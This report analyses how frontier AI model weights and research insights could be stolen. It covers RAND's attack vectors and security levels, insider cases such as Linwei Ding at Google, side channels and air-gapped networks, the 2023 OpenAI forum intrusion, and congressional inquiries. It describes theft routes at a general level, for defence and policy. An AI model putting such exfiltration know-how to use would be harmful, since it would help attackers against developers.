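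Nine of RAND's 38 attack vectors score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for at least one kind of state operation (RAND counts eight in its own text). They include planted employees, side channels and armed break-ins. No HPC center has publicly reported an intrusion of this kind, so AI companies can't use HPC experience to estimate how often such intrusions happen.

RAND scores bribery as highly for crime syndicates as for ordinary state operations. The academic record therefore contains little about some criminal methods as well as state ones.

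Academic centers have probably reported few cases of bribed insiders largely because attackers have easier ways in. An intelligence service that wants files from an open HPC center can steal a researcher's password or have a real scientist apply for an account, so it doesn't need to bribe an administrator. If an AI company closes those routes with hardware keys and managed laptops, a determined attacker will have to try something harder, and the academic record becomes a worse guide as the company's security improves. Some centers may also have missed such attacks, since a bribed employee who copies a file leaves few traces that network monitors detect.

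### Recruited and planted staff

Criminals have already tried to bribe employees of large companies. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to install malware on the company's network, so that his associates could steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told the company, which called the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty. The case supports RAND's view that a criminal syndicate could use bribery, but also shows that an attempt can fail at the first approach to an employee.

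North Korea has placed people in remote technology jobs under stolen identities, mostly to earn money for the state. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one of them as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. The company noticed only when malware began to load on the laptop it had sent him.

Anthropic's warning in its S-1 about people hired under false identities is therefore plausible. This kind of fraud would gain an attacker little at an HPC center that a stolen account doesn't provide, but at an AI company it could bring a managed laptop, a hardware key and a place on an approved list. Without these, an outsider with a stolen password would be kept out.

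RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. NCSA's record contains one insider who mined cryptocurrency and no one who sold access. A company that planned its defenses from that record alone would spend too little on vetting, on rules requiring two people to approve access, and on giving staff a safe way to report an approach like the one in Nevada.

### Equipment and physical access

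A cluster's owner has to trust whoever made and delivered the machines. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence abused that kind of trust by secretly owning Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and weakening the devices it sold to governments, as RAND (2024) recounts. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff opening parcels of network equipment on their way to customers and installing implants.

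HPC centers and AI companies buy processors, network cards and management controllers from many of the same manufacturers, so a tampered component could reach either. But an agency that had spent years preparing one would probably save it for targets that justify the risk of exposure. HPC centers have found no such components, but few take their servers apart to look, and we would expect the same result if the technique were rare or if agencies had used it only elsewhere.

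Physical theft is simpler, since the largest K2 model would fit on a laptop drive. Carelessness has also exposed very large files before. RAND mentions the theft of a laptop that held personal data on 17.5 million American veterans and service members. It also notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into.

Locks and guards stop many such attempts. RAND scores evasion of physical access controls at 1 for crime syndicates but 5 for the most capable states. A developer that rents space in several data centers has to ask about the guards at each one.

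### Side channels and isolated networks

A side channel is information that a machine gives off by accident, for example through its power use, radio emissions or sound. RAND describes how the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.

Side channels are usually too slow to carry a whole model. One technique uses an isolated computer's speaker to send data as sound too high for people to hear. At an assumed 20 bits a second, sending a terabyte of weights this way would take more than 12,000 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds. Side channels therefore matter to a company that relies on encryption, because a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key.

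Disconnecting a network from the internet does not fully isolate it. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET, which found 17 families of malware built to reach isolated networks through USB devices. ESET suspected states in every case. One of RAND's experts said that automated tests on classified networks find accidental connections to the outside about 300 times a year. Classified networks are far better guarded than any open HPC center, so an AI company that moves its weights onto an isolated network should still test it for outside connections.

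### Where the five security levels lead

The lower levels, 1 and 2, look much like good practice at an HPC center. They consist largely of prompt patching, multifactor login, logging and a limited number of known copies of the weights. The intrusion record supports all of these measures, and RAND found that experts largely agreed on them.

From RAND's level 3 upward, a company has to assume that the attacker already has a working account or knows of a flaw that the company doesn't. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The company needs two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. The earlier version of Anthropic's policy that excluded sophisticated insiders set a lower standard than level 3.

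Experts disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered that unnecessary or unrealistic. They also disagreed about limiting output speed. Supporters called the limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while critics called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Based on the bandwidth arithmetic, the limits make sense for clusters that only train models, but the critics have a stronger case when a service sends text to millions of customers.

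RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach level 5, which would require new hardware and probably help from the national security agencies. Hardly any users of an academic center would accept supervised access to their own files or a ban on devices near the machines, so the center can't test these measures for the industry.

### Ideas that leave in a conversation

The discussion so far concerns files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's framework to techniques and design knowledge. These exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so an employee can reveal a technique in conversation without copying anything.

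Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which cut it to roughly a third each year. If a rival learned a year's worth of those improvements, a training run that would have cost it $170 million, Stanford's estimate for the largest Llama 3.1 model, would cost about $60 million. Some of the methods would probably have become public anyway, so the saving would shrink with time, as it does for stolen weights.

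Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. The experts they consulted considered human weaknesses highly exploitable by every class of attacker, including amateurs. An attacker doesn't need to recruit a researcher who says too much at a conference, and an egress limit would not detect the leak.

Their main remedy is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what their work requires. At the two highest levels, it also includes shielded rooms, government-style vetting and travel restrictions. This would hurt an AI company's research more than tight control of the weights would, because researchers make progress partly by hearing about one another's failures. A company may therefore reasonably protect its weights against states while protecting most of its ideas only against ordinary criminals. Stolen weights also reveal some of the methods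 behind them.

HPC centers have little experience preventing insiders from sharing what they know, because their users want to publish their methods and the centers have had no reason to stop them.

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

The best-documented insider case in the AI industry involved plans for supercomputers, not a model. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and starting in May 2022 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, the servers that hold them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

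Ding pasted the material into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Meanwhile, he became chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another. When he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that he would seem to be at work.

Google noticed an upload that month and questioned him. Ding said he had only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google learned the rest after he resigned, when it found out he had presented his startup to investors in Beijing. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

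Almost none of the defenses built for HPC centers would have stopped him. He had a legitimate account and a company laptop, and didn't need administrator rights or a second machine. Even with bandwidth capped at 1 megabit a second, he could have transferred all 1,000 PDFs in a little over two hours if they averaged one megabyte each. A rule against personal cloud accounts on work laptops would have been more useful, as would an alert when an employee opens many design documents outside their own project.

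The Ding case is weaker evidence about state operations. Prosecutors argued that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, as the charge of economic espionage requires. They didn't have to show that any agency had directed him, and his behavior fits an entrepreneur who hoped for state support. RAND would place him in OC3, which makes it more worrying that his theft continued for over a year at one of the world's best-defended companies.

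### The intrusion into OpenAI's messages

In early 2023, a hacker entered a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but it didn't tell the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been taken. The *New York Times* revealed the incident in July 2024.

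The theft is an early example of the route that worries Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, since messages between researchers can contain ideas worth stealing. It also shows how much outsiders depend on the victim for information. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check its executives' view of who the hacker was. OpenAI had defensible reasons for staying silent, and a company that lost something more valuable would have stronger ones.

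After the incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a memo to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him and said the memo wasn't the reason. It also disputed his account of its security.

### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have begun asking for facts that outsiders lack. By May 2025, the House Judiciary Committee was studying the theft of AI secrets, including model weights, according to The Washington Times (2025). On April 29, 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They cited Ding's conviction and requested answers by late May.

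*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the senators' nine questions. The senators asked how many people have privileged access to the weights and how that number has changed. The answers would fill one of the largest gaps in public knowledge. They also asked whether each company believes it can protect its weights against Chinese attackers, and whether it would tell the government if it suspected a theft.

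Several of the senators' questions to AI companies were about employees who are Chinese citizens. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* describes this interest in insiders as a shift from a narrower concern with hacking. The senators relied partly on a 2025 report that claimed Chinese intelligence pressures ethnic Chinese abroad, especially those with family or money in China.

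Such pressure is a real risk, but nationality is a poor test for it. If a company employs 500 Chinese citizens and one of them is working for Beijing, excluding all 500 would remove 499 innocent people and do nothing about a bribed American or a North Korean with a stolen identity. Restricting what any single employee can copy protects against all three.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, questioned witnesses about distillation at a hearing in April, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Alper, Reuters) reports that by the end of September he had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or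 another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for details of their defenses. He warned that a single theft by China could wipe out the American lead.

The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters. They can answer Congress in private, and public counts of attempted thefts remain hard to find. Even complete answers would cover only the attempts the companies had noticed.

### Known leaks and possible thefts

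As of December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are known.

Two well-known leaks required no break-in because they came from people who had received the model legitimately. The developer could not get the weights back in either case. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of one of its models.

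One explanation for the lack of confirmed thefts is that states and their companies haven't needed to steal weights. Many capable models are free to download, and distillation gives rivals part of what they want from the others at little risk. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, Chinese developers already have an effective method that is cheaper than stealing weights.

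The gap between the two countries' models also fits this explanation. In testimony to Khanna's committee in April 2026, Mahmood put China about seven months behind the United States. A company that released stolen weights as its own product would have no such gap, so the gap is decent evidence that Chinese developers aren't openly selling copies of the best American models. But the gap would look the same if an intelligence agency were running a stolen model in secret.

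Cost is unlikely to have deterred anyone from trying to steal a frontier model. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, and thinks a thief would save more than the direct cost of training. A standard state operation costs up to $10 million on RAND's scale. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, it could look like a reasonable investment to a government with the hardware to run the stolen model.

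The other explanation is that thefts have happened and stayed secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public can't examine the cases they may have had in mind, but their experience is consistent with the few known cases. OpenAI's 2023 intrusion came out through a newspaper, and the KGB's part in the Berkeley case took more than two years to emerge.

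Too little time has passed for the absence of reported thefts to mean much, either. RAND cites research in which attackers typically knew of a zero-day for about five years before anyone else discovered it. A theft may come to light sooner or later than a software flaw, but with a similar delay, even a theft in March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released, would stay hidden until 2028.

The lack of confirmed thefts is strong evidence that none have happened only if victims usually detect and disclose them, and victims are least likely to detect state operations. The lack of confirmed cases should therefore reassure a developer much more about criminals, who would probably have demanded a ransom or published the model, than about states. The joint House report also has a classified annex, so some officials may have better evidence than the public.
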